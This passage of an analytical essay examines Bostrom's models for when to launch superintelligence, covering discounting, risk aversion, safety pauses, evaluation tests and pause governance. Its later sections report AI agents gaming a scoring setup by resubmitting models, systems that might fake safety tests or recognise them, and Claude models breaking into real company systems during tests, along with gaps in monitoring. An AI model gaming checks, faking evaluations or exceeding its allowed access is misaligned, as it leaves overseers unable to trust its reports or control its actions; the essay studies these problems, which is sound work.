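The best wait changes most in the case that starts at 20% and improves by 10% a year, where it goes from eight months to more than eight years. The difference in life expectancy is no longer trivial either. With the rising hazard, people would expect to live 1,134 years if they launched after eight months and 1,199 if they waited for the best date.

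This doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the curve. If the group's death rate stayed at 0.77% forever, the best wait in that case would be 11 years. If the rate doubled in the first ten years, which is faster than the 40-year average allows, the best wait would still be nearly seven years. Life tables would probably give a wait between those two.

The two versions agree for waits of about thirty years, because by then the group's death rate has reached Bostrom's. The overall pattern also holds, with short waits still best when progress is fast and an immediate launch still best when the risk is low. When progress is very slow and the risk starts at 50%, the best choice is now to wait seven years instead of launching immediately, but this raises life expectancy only from 700 years to about 710, and most of that gain is the time lived before the launch.

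The impression that moderate risks call for almost no delay is mistaken. A constant hazard is a normal simplification in a first model, but Bostrom also keeps the 2.5% hazard as the starting point in later models, including those with discounting or with safety progress that varies over time. The short waits in those models are therefore probably too short as well.

The analysis so far uses one average death rate for everyone alive today. An 80-year-old is much more likely to die in a given year than the average person, so they would be better off with an earlier date.

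### One percentage point a year

As a rule of thumb, if only people alive today count, another year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point. This rounds off the earlier comparison of expected deaths, in which everyday causes killed 1% of people in about 16 months.

The condition from the timing model shows how good the rule is. Waiting is worthwhile if the yearly fall in risk, r × p, is greater than h × (1 − p) − m1. In percentage points, the fall has to be at least this large:

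| Catastrophe risk now | At today's death rate (0.77%) | At the group's death rate in ten years (1.1%) | At Bostrom's constant hazard (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Requiring one point is somewhat too strict today and about right in ten years if the risk is low by then. The requirement is lower when the risk is high, because people who die while waiting lose less if the launch would probably have killed them anyway.

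The rule uses percentage points, while the timing model uses percentages. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 20% risk falls by two points in the first year, but a 5% risk falls by only half a point. At this rate, following the rule means waiting until the risk is down to 10%. That takes about seven years from 20% and 15 years from 50%. Both are close to the corrected waits above, and the wait from 20% is much longer than Bostrom's eight months.

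Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, described this rule in a 2025 discussion about whether it is wrong to work for AI companies. He doesn't accept it himself, because he thinks the future matters far more than the 8 billion people alive now. He objected that people who applied it consistently would more likely than not drive humanity extinct within a century, since they would accept at least a 1% chance of death every year in exchange for faster AI. His arithmetic is right, because at 1% a year the chance of extinction passes 50% after 69 years and reaches 63% after 100.

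Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from an AI takeover, replied that humanity would not keep facing this gamble, because he doesn't expect many other choices in which people could live much longer by risking human control over the future. And someone who wants as many living people as possible to reach 1,000 should not keep taking gambles that will probably kill them all, unless there is no safer way to achieve that.

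Greenblatt is right about the model. People who wait for a safer launch face the launch risk once, when they launch, rather than every year. They use the rule only to decide when another year of waiting is no longer worth the deaths. With risk falling by 10% a year, following the rule would leave them with a one-time risk of at most about 10%. This is a terrible risk, but it is far lower than the near-certain extinction that would result from taking it endlessly.

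Habryka's arithmetic would matter more if superintelligence arrived in stages rather than all at once. If companies released ten increasingly powerful systems, and each had a 6% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be 46%, even though each release might look acceptable. Greenblatt's answer works only if the first success makes the later steps safe.

One reader of Bostrom's paper applied the objection to the past, arguing that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result. The now-or-never model does have this implication. If a project had a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with the 40 they already had, they could expect 53.6 years on average, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction. The option of waiting weakens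 the case for gambling, but only for a generation that could have expected the risk to fall within its own lifetime.

The rule allows quite long delays. Greenblatt thought that waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability would probably make sense even for someone who counts only living people. Meanwhile, people could use AI at or a little below the level of top human experts, under strict control, which might reduce the number who die during the wait. Ten years would pass the test if the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its current level each year, since even the tenth year would remove almost two percentage points. If the risk started at 20% and fell at the same rate, the last few years would fail the test.

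He added that the rule does count against the much longer pauses that MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, often discusses. Habryka agreed that the case for slowing down is a lot weaker if future people don't matter, but guessed that even then it would be foolish to rush towards AGI as companies were doing at the time.

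## How do impatience, better lives and risk aversion change the date?

The timing model so far values every year of life equally, however far off it is and whatever it is like. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Take again the case where the catastrophe risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. His changes move the best date by a few years, and they partly cancel out:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with a rising death rate |
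|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 14.8 years |
| 3% time discounting | 11.3 years | 15.1% | 16.4 years |
| The same, and life is twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 24.7% | 9.9 years |
| The same, and people are risk-averse over life years | 8.4 years | 20.6% | 11.4 years |

The last column uses the rising death rate instead of Bostrom's constant 2.5%, which makes each wait 3 to 5.5 years longer.

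### Impatience

The time discount rate, ρ, measures how much less a year of life counts for each year that it lies in the future. Bostrom uses it for pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. The model accounts separately for the chance of dying first. At a rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year, and one a century from now counts 5% as much.

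With a constant death rate m and an annual discount rate ρ, a life expectancy of 1/m years is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. If ρ is 3%, the 40 years that people expect without a launch are worth 18.2 discounted years, and the 1,400 years they expect after a successful one are worth 32.6. Discounting therefore makes the longer life 1.8 times as valuable as the shorter one, instead of 35 times, and lowers the highest risk worth taking in a now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%. Endless life would be worth 33.3 discounted years, only slightly more than a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

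The date changes much less than this. The launch-now threshold and the best wait become

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + ρ + r)/(m0 − m1)]

The threshold falls from 18.6% to 15.1%, and the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. The wait is 10.4 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 12.5 years at 5%.

The effect is small because discounting shrinks both the loss people risk by waiting and the benefit of a safer launch. But the year of ordinary life they get during a year's delay keeps its full value. At the best date without discounting, a year's delay gives people that year plus a safer launch worth 27.5 years. With discounting, the safer launch is worth only half a year, so the year of ordinary life is most of the reason to wait.

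Discounting matters far more when safety progress is slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, people who don't discount should launch at once, but people who discount at 3% should wait 29 years. If the risk starts at 80%, discounting at 3% lengthens the wait from 14 years to 76. These delays come from Bostrom's own medium rate, although he concludes that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high". If a 50% risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years. At the model's death rate, about 97% of the people alive today would have died by then, so for today's population this is nearly the same as never launching.

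Pure time preference may not belong in a question about people's interests. A 35-year-old who discounts at 3% gives the year they turn 75 only 30% of the weight they give this year. At 75, they will presumably value that year as much as they value this one now. Bostrom includes discounting because decision-makers often do it, and he doesn't argue that it's good for them.

Real impatience may not follow a constant rate either. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who balks at cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% per minute to explain that hesitation. People who felt this way about the launch could choose a sensible date and then put it off every time it arrived.

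### Better lives

Let q0 and q1 again be the quality of a year of life before and after launch. The threshold becomes

p* = [m0 + ρ − (q0/q1) × (m1 + ρ)]/(m0 + ρ + r)

At a discount rate of 3%, making life after launch twice as good raises the threshold from 15.1% to 24.7%, and the wait falls to 6.7 years. These are the best waits for other combinations, including several that Bostrom doesn't list but that follow from the formula:

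| Life after launch | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality as now | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Unlimited quality | 9.1 years | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, quality hardly matters. A successful launch is already worth 35 ordinary lifetimes, and making it worth 70 or 350 changes almost nothing.

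Even an unlimited prize doesn't justify launching at once if the risk is high enough. As q1 grows, the term with q0/q1 disappears, and the threshold approaches an upper bound:

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r) = 0.055/0.160 = 34%

Suppose the prize is so large that nothing else counts. Launching today at a 50% risk gives people half of it on average. If they wait a year, the chance of success rises to 55%, but the prize is worth 5.4% less because some people die and the rest get it a year later. Waiting therefore gives them 52% of the prize, so they should wait. If today's risk is 20%, launching now gives them 80% of the prize and waiting gives them 78%, so they should launch. The size of the prize doesn't affect either comparison, because a larger prize increases the loss from dying during the wait and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion.

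The table also shows that a higher discount rate means a later launch if life afterwards is no better than now, but an earlier one if it is twice as good. When quality stays the same, a launch does little for most people in the first few years, since they would probably have been alive anyway. The benefit comes mainly in later years, and discounting reduces its value. When life becomes twice as good, the benefit starts on the day of the launch, and impatient people don't want to put it off.

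According to the formula, discounting favours an earlier launch once q1/q0 is above

1 + (m0 − m1)/r

With 10% yearly safety progress, impatience becomes a reason for haste only if life after launch is more than 23% better than life before it. If it were exactly 23% better, the best wait would be 9.3 years at any discount rate. With 1% yearly progress, life after launch would have to be 3.4 times as good before impatience favored haste.

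If the average person's quality weight today were 0.8, with 1 as full health, curing all illness would make life only 1.25 times as good, and the best wait at 3% would be 9.2 years. To shorten the wait to 6.7 years, life would have to improve in ways that a health scale doesn't measure, such as more wealth or free time. Such improvements are plausible, but with a risk aversion over consumption of 3, as in Jones's most cautious case, even infinite wealth would shorten the wait only from 11.3 years to 10.4.

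### Risk aversion over years of life

Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. The models so far treat this gamble as exactly fair. To allow for people who would refuse it, he values each outcome with a power function:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here x is total discounted future QALYs, and γ measures risk aversion over that total. Doubling x makes the outcome twice as good at γ = 0, but only 67% better at Bostrom's medium value of 0.26. His low and high values are 0.15 and 0.35.

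These values describe fairly mild risk aversion. Even at 0.35 and without discounting, someone with 40 years left would take a coin flip between dying today and living another 116 years. In a now-or-never choice, they would accept up to a 90% risk of death for a chance at the 1,400 years, compared with 97% for a risk-neutral person.

It's no surprise, then, that the waits change little. With 3% discounting and life twice as good, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 7.7, 8.4 or 9.0 as γ goes from low to high. Bostrom also reports the risk at launch for the medium value, which is 20.6% instead of 24.7%. The effect is clearer in borderline cases:

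- If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, risk-neutral people should launch at once. Risk-averse people should wait 1.1 years, until the risk is 17.9%.
- If it starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the wait goes from nothing to 4.4 years. The launch still has a 48% chance of killing everyone.

The threshold now depends on the initial risk. At 10% yearly progress, it ranges from 17.9% for people who start at a 20% risk to 21.6% for those who start at 95% or more. People who start at a high risk wait longer, so they have already lived more years by launch, and a failure is less bad for them.

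Some of the results in Bostrom's tables come from the shape of the power function and probably don't reflect anything people want. For example, if a 20% risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is three days. This is because a power function is infinitely steep at zero, which makes the first few days of certain life worth almost any sacrifice.

As a check, Bostrom also tries an exponential function:

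u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ

Relative risk aversion in this form is κ × x, so people care less about risk when few QALYs are at stake and more when there are many. He sets κ at 0.004 so that this matches the power function with γ = 0.26 when x is 65.1, the number of discounted QALYs people get from a successful launch today if life becomes twice as good. The best wait is then 7.4 years instead of 8.4. People launch earlier because, at the best date in this case, even a success leaves them with a total below 65.1. Without discounting, κ × x for 1,400 years at today's quality would be 5.6, and they would be far more cautious than anyone in Bostrom's power model.

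### Two gambles, one of them averaged away

Bostrom averages over everyone who might die while waiting before he applies these functions, so the people in his model are risk-averse about the launch but risk-neutral about cancer and heart attacks. This is a problem because someone who dreads an early death should mind dying of cancer in three years as much as being killed by AI in three years.

Applying the power function to each person's own lifespan treats waiting and launching alike, as gambles with one's life, so risk aversion gives little reason to prefer either. With γ at 0.26, the best wait is 7.6 years rather than 8.4, which removes about half of the added caution. Without discounting, almost all of the added caution disappears, and the best wait is 9.3 years, compared with 9.2 for risk-neutral people.

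Bostrom's version could still suit a planner who worries about humanity's average outcome and doesn't want to risk it on one event. But his values for γ come from studies that asked individuals about their own lives.

### Ten-year questions and 1,400-year lives

For the range of γ, Bostrom cites two health-economics papers, by Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) and by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006). *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, a working paper by the same team as the 2006 article, shows what measuring γ involves.

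They asked 977 people in Spain how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in various states of illness. They used the answers to predict how another 300 people would compare lives in which the same illnesses lasted up to a year, followed by nine healthy years. If every year counted equally, the predictions should have matched the second group's answers, but they matched, within sampling error, for only 7 of 41 health states. With a power function with an exponent of 0.65 (a γ of 0.35), they matched for 32, and with an exponential function, for about ten.

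Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues point out that nobody in the survey was offered a gamble, so the curve can't measure risk aversion in the usual sense. It reflects a mix of impatience and the declining value of extra years, and the two are hard to separate. Bostrom applies a γ from this literature to QALYs he has already discounted at 3%, so he probably counts some of the impatience twice. For an exponential function the overlap is exact, because (1 − e^(−κT))/κ is the value of T years discounted at rate κ. The exponent of 0.65 also implies more curvature than earlier studies found, since their exponents ranged from 0.74 to 1.03.

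Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013) did use gambles in *Prospect theory in the health domain*. They asked 80 business students in Rotterdam to imagine that they had 30 healthy years left, and to compare certain gains or losses of years with 50:50 gambles. Most were cautious. In one question, the typical student would accept an even chance of gaining 8.5 years only if the possible loss was no more than about four years. But the students valued each extra year almost as much as the one before. They were cautious about gains mainly because they treated a 50% chance as if it were 46%. They also gave losses about 18% more weight than equal gains.

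If treating 50% as 46% is a mistake, we should ignore it when judging what is good for people, and γ for gains should be close to zero. The evidence for Bostrom's range is therefore weaker than it looks, and the range could be too high or too low.

All of this evidence concerns lives of ordinary length. Attema and colleagues offered gains of at most 20 years. They capped losses at 20 of the 30 years, partly because the possibility of immediate death had distorted answers in earlier studies. The possible outcomes of launching superintelligence include immediate death and a gain of more than a thousand years, so they lie outside the tested range at both ends.

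The power function makes the strong assumption that people would give up the same proportion of their remaining life for better health whether they had ten years left or 1,400. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) describes the evidence for this as mixed, even for the durations that researchers have studied. The function also implies attitudes to risk that don't sound like most people's. With γ below 1, it has no upper limit, so a long enough life would justify almost any risk in a now-or-never choice. With γ at 1 or above, immediate death is infinitely bad, and nobody would accept any risk of it.

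### If the value of a longer life has a limit

Some people might think that no life, however long, could be worth more than a certain multiple of the one they expect. Suppose that a successful launch can be worth at most C years of life as it is now. Without discounting, the threshold becomes

p* = m0 × (1 − 40/C)/(m0 + r)

and the best waits from a 50% risk are:

| Most that success can be worth (C) | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Launch-now threshold | Best wait |
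|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 15.3% | 11.2 years |
| 80 years | 50% | 9.6% | 15.7 years |
| 50 years | 20% | 3.8% | 24.4 years |

Readers can use the coin flip to find their own row. Anyone who would refuse a 50% chance of immediate death, no matter how long and healthy a life they could win, has a limit below 80 years. With the rising death rate, the best wait for a limit of 80 years is about 23 years, and the risk at launch is then 4.4%.

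Häggström guesses that most people wouldn't run even a 1% risk for the chance to live to 1,000, which implies a much lower limit. If no length of life could change their minds, C would be about 40.4 years at most, and the best wait would be at least 53 years at the constant death rate. Nearly three-quarters of the people alive today would have died by then. Bostrom's range for γ doesn't cover such people, and we can't tell how many there are from surveys about ten or twenty years of life.

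## When should a pause come, and could one be carried out well?

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today, which nobody can do yet, and that safety research removes the same share of the risk every year. Bostrom drops both assumptions by splitting the wait in two. Phase 1 lasts until someone can build superintelligence, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launching it. For many settings of this model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

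The length of Phase 2 may also be easier to control. The length of Phase 1 depends mostly on technical difficulty and on how much competing companies invest. When Phase 1 ends, company leaders or policymakers may be able to decide whether to hold back a system that already works.

### Four stages of safety progress

During Phase 1, safety researchers can only study weaker AI and guess which of their techniques will carry over. Bostrom assumes that they remove 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. Once the real system exists, they can look for ways it fails while raising its capabilities slowly, build oversight into it, and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause. The windfall fades because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

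| Stage of the pause | Length | Risk removed per year | Share of the risk left at the end | Launch-now threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% | 3% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% | 12% |
| 2c | 5 years | 10% (or 5%) | 31% (or 40%) | 25% (or 37%) |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly | 53% |

The lengths and rates are Bostrom's, and the last two columns follow from them. The thresholds are for people who discount at 3% and expect life to become twice as good. Including risk aversion would lower the thresholds somewhat.

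One month of stage 2a reduces the risk by the same amount as eleven months of Phase 1, when the risk falls by 10% a year. But this windfall lasts only 3.6 months, so even at 70% a year it removes 30% of the risk. About half of the original risk remains after 16 months.

Each time progress slows, the level of risk that justifies waiting longer jumps. Suppose the risk is 30% when the pause begins. Stage 2a lowers it to 21%, which is above the 12% threshold for stage 2b, so people should keep waiting. Stage 2b lowers it to 16%, which is below the 25% threshold for waiting any longer, so they should launch.

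These are some of the best pauses in Bostrom's results when safety research removes 10% of the risk per year in Phase 1 and in stage 2c. His results include mild risk aversion. The risks at launch follow from his rates.

| When superintelligence becomes possible | Pause if today's risk is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% | Risk at launch in the three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 10%, 19%, 25% |
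| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 8%, 15%, 21% |
| In 10 years | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 5%, 10%, 15% |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 2%, 4%, 7% |

Of the 44 pauses in Bostrom's full table, 32 last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because those are the points at which a stage ends. The result of "months to a few years" therefore follows largely from the assumed lengths of the stages. If the windfall lasted three years instead of 16 months, many of the pauses would last about three years too. Bostrom offers the stages as an illustration and gives no data for their lengths.

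The constant 2.5% death rate also shortens the pauses, as it did in the simpler model. At today's rate of 0.77%, the thresholds for the four stages would be about 2%, 7%, 16% and 39%. If superintelligence were possible now with a 50% risk, the risk would fall to 26% after the first two stages. Risk-neutral people would then wait another six months with the constant death rate, but more than four years with the rising one.

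### Is it worth hurrying through Phase 1?

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1, even to zero. Six of his eight scenarios have a Phase 1 to shorten, and he tries seven levels of risk in each. In 34 of those 42 cases, the best time to launch is before superintelligence would have been possible at the normal pace.

Hurrying to build superintelligence can be worthwhile even for people who intend to pause before launching it. If they have only so many years before the launch, the years spent working with the real system improve safety more. This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but it doesn't hold at every level of risk. If superintelligence is five years away and today's risk is 80%, people should take all five years and then pause for three more, because the safety gained from having the real system wouldn't reduce the danger enough by itself.

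The results look more drastic when the risks at launch are included. If superintelligence is 20 years away, launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year, then people would launch in 20.3 years at the normal pace, with a 4% risk. With a free choice, they would skip Phase 1, pause for 4.1 years, and accept a 19% risk to launch 16 years sooner.

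With the constant death rate, the average person has a 73% chance of living to see a successful launch on the fast path, compared with 58% on the slow one. With the rising death rate, the chances are 78% and 76%. Extending the fast path's pause to 6.3 years would raise its chance to 80%, so the fast path is still better, but only slightly.

That small advantage also depends on the assumption in Bostrom's model that hurrying does no harm beyond losing the safety research that would have been done in Phase 1. If a rushed project produced a system with about 30% more risk at every stage (20% at launch instead of 15%), the advantage would disappear. An increase of that size wouldn't be surprising, since the usual way to speed up AI is to compete harder, and competing companies have less time for safety. The argument for pausing late is stronger than the argument for hurrying to reach that point.

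### Launching on evidence instead of a date

In the models so far, people know how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last timing model, they don't know, but they can test it. The catastrophe risk starts at 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk through the same four stages. Researchers run a new test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth since the last one. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current catastrophe risk.

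Suppose superintelligence has just become possible. The first test comes about ten weeks into the pause, when each of the seven possible risks has fallen by a fifth. The average is then 40%, so the system passes with a probability of 60%. By Bayes' rule, researchers update by multiplying the old probability of each value by the chance that such a system would pass, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%:

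| Starting risk | Risk at the first test | Probability before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14% | 23% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 80% | 64% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| 95% | 76% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| 99% | 79% | 14% | 5% | 28% |

For example, a system that started with a 20% risk would pass 84% of the time. The seven chances of passing add up to 4.2, so after a pass, the probability that the system started at that level is 0.84/4.2, or 20%. A pass lowers the average risk from 40% to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%.

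The best plan is now a rule for deciding when to launch based on test results. Bostrom finds it by working backwards from the end of the schedule in steps of 0.05 years. At each step, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for every belief the tests might have produced. If superintelligence is five years away and research removes 10% of the risk a year, the rule leads to a launch after an average of 4.7 months for the safest of the seven types of system and 5.6 years for the most dangerous.

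Without tests, people in this scenario would pause for 1.5 years whatever the system was like, and launch with an average risk of 15.1%. With tests, they pause for 3.0 years on average and launch at 11.5%. Tests can also speed things up. If superintelligence is possible now, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. (Bostrom describes the seven values as the risk at the start of the pause. But his no-test results come out right only if they are today's risk, which Phase 1 then lowers.)

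The gain in expected utility is modest, from 0.06% to 3.6%. Bostrom attributes this to the tests being few and not very sensitive. His schedule has only two in the first 16 months, while a real developer would run thousands. But he also makes an assumption that favors testing, which is that a dangerous system can't fake a pass. If it could fake a pass on nine out of ten tests that it would otherwise fail, passing a test would lower the average risk only from 40% to 39%. More tests wouldn't help much if the system could fake them all in the same way.

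Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### How fast does safety research go with AI's help?

The windfall depends partly on AI doing safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a limited version of this. It had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them in half-hour runs on a single chip, and sharing the results.

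The best methods improved all ten behaviours on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers on seven of the behaviours, and on average the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, since each researcher had one attempt of up to eight hours, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

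In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The experiment is fairly close to what Bostrom envisions for a pause, with AI helping to make a stronger AI safe.

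It supports his windfall for problems that someone can already measure, but it's much less clear whether it does so for catastrophe risk. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may also appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment slow. The researchers worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and the agents made little effort to hide it.

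These limits fit the general shape of Bostrom's curve, with quick gains followed by slow ones. But the quick gains may come from fixing the behaviours least likely to kill everyone. If so, the first 16 months of a pause would lower the catastrophe risk by much less than half.

### Would anyone notice that a system was dangerous?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, as of July 2026, catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. It lists several limitations that would undermine safety tests. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and may recognise tests more often, and dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models get bigger.

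Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

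This is a problem for a plan that relies on tests during Phase 2. Limited capability is the only reason for safety that is certain to be gone by then, and the reviewers had less confidence in the remaining ones, alignment training and monitoring.

A case from the same summer shows how a problem can go unnoticed. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The second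 search is reassuring about these incidents, but the fourth had gone unnoticed for seven months, about twice as long as stage 2a.

It may also be hard to tell when Phase 2 has begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If a company and its outside reviewers can't agree on whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, they may also disagree about when to start a pause.

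Something like a pause may already be under way. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that both companies have internal models that are far stronger than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Many employees doubted that anyone could release the strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic said that doing so would not in itself make a model safe.

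Bostrom's model leaves out this last problem because it assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch. But a system that people study and use inside a company, and that thieves might steal, is also dangerous during the pause. If this danger came to 5% a year, the launch-now threshold would rise from 12% to 23% in stage 2b and from 25% to 43% in stage 2c, so the best pause would be shorter. Better containment would therefore make a longer pause worthwhile, even if it didn't make the launch safer.

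### A leader that uses up its lead

The timing models assume that someone can choose the date. Bostrom considers three ways a pause might happen, and he seems most comfortable with the one in which a leading developer spends some or all of its lead on extra safety work. This needs no government, new regulator or enforcement, and it can't last forever, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the second company might agree to stop as well.

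But leads are short. Bostrom puts them at a few months and says it's unclear who is ahead. On his schedule, a three-month pause removes 26% of the risk, a six-month pause 34% and a one-year pause 43%. A leader that started with a 30% risk and had six months to spare would launch at about 20%. That reduction is well worth having, but the risk would still be above the 12% at which stage 2b stops being worthwhile. And if the leader isn't satisfied after six months, the decision passes to a competitor that may not have done the same work.

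Companies could get more time by slowing down together, if each could check on the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay that every leading company give outside evaluators such as METR the same access that employees have. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and said Anthropic would do it without waiting for the other companies.

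Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right that an evaluator who can't stop a launch isn't like a bank regulator. But companies that only need to know whether a competitor is keeping a promise could learn that from an observer without any power, provided they trust its reports.

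### A government moratorium

A government could hold everyone back for longer. Bostrom thinks it would also bring more ways to fail:

- Bad rules could create paperwork that slows useful products and does nothing about the real danger.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, with less openness, perhaps less competent safety research, and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup.
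- Companies could move to countries with weaker rules.
- If hardware and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the moratorium ended.
- A moratorium that came too early could look pointless, and people might then refuse a later one that they really needed.

He worries more about a moratorium that comes from a mass movement against AI than about one that officials adopt for practical reasons, because the first would be harder to lift. He sees an advantage in theory to rules that allow a launch once a system meets safety standards, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough. METR's doubts about detection suggest that he is right for now.

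Members of the US Congress are trying anyway. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the AI policy publication Transformer ran in December 2026, there are three main proposals, none of which is law. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would do before that point:

- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
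- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Requiring approval before release is close to Bostrom's idea of pausing at the end. Limits on capability growth could also slow Phase 1, which he thinks is usually the wrong time to delay. Timing is another problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law today, they would begin in mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027. The 18-month wait is also longer than stages 2a and 2b combined.

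### An international ban

If only one country stops, development can continue elsewhere. An international agreement with real inspections would prevent this, and it might also keep the work from moving into secret military programmes. Bostrom's main objection is that a strict global ban would leave nowhere to develop AI, so a temporary halt could easily become permanent, and the authority that enforced it could become totalitarian. If enforcement were weak, the work would continue in the least cooperative countries or in the secret programmes of countries that had signed.

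He is more hopeful about smaller agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when they became able to build dangerous systems, neither could pause alone without falling behind. But both could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but doesn't say how likely any of them is. He also mentions a few possible benefits of a pause, such as more money for safety research, but doesn't make a similar list of what could go wrong if nobody paused. A race would also have side effects, including several that he attributes to pauses, such as secrecy and military control. The list is a good guide to designing a pause, but it doesn't show that not pausing would be better.

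### What if the pause never ends?

For people alive today, the worst failure on the list is a pause that becomes permanent. Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen. People may put off a frightening step each time it comes due, like a hesitant swimmer. Or the decision may always lie with people who are neither very old nor very sick, and who could benefit from waiting a few decades. By the time those decades had passed, a new group with the same reasons to wait would have replaced them.

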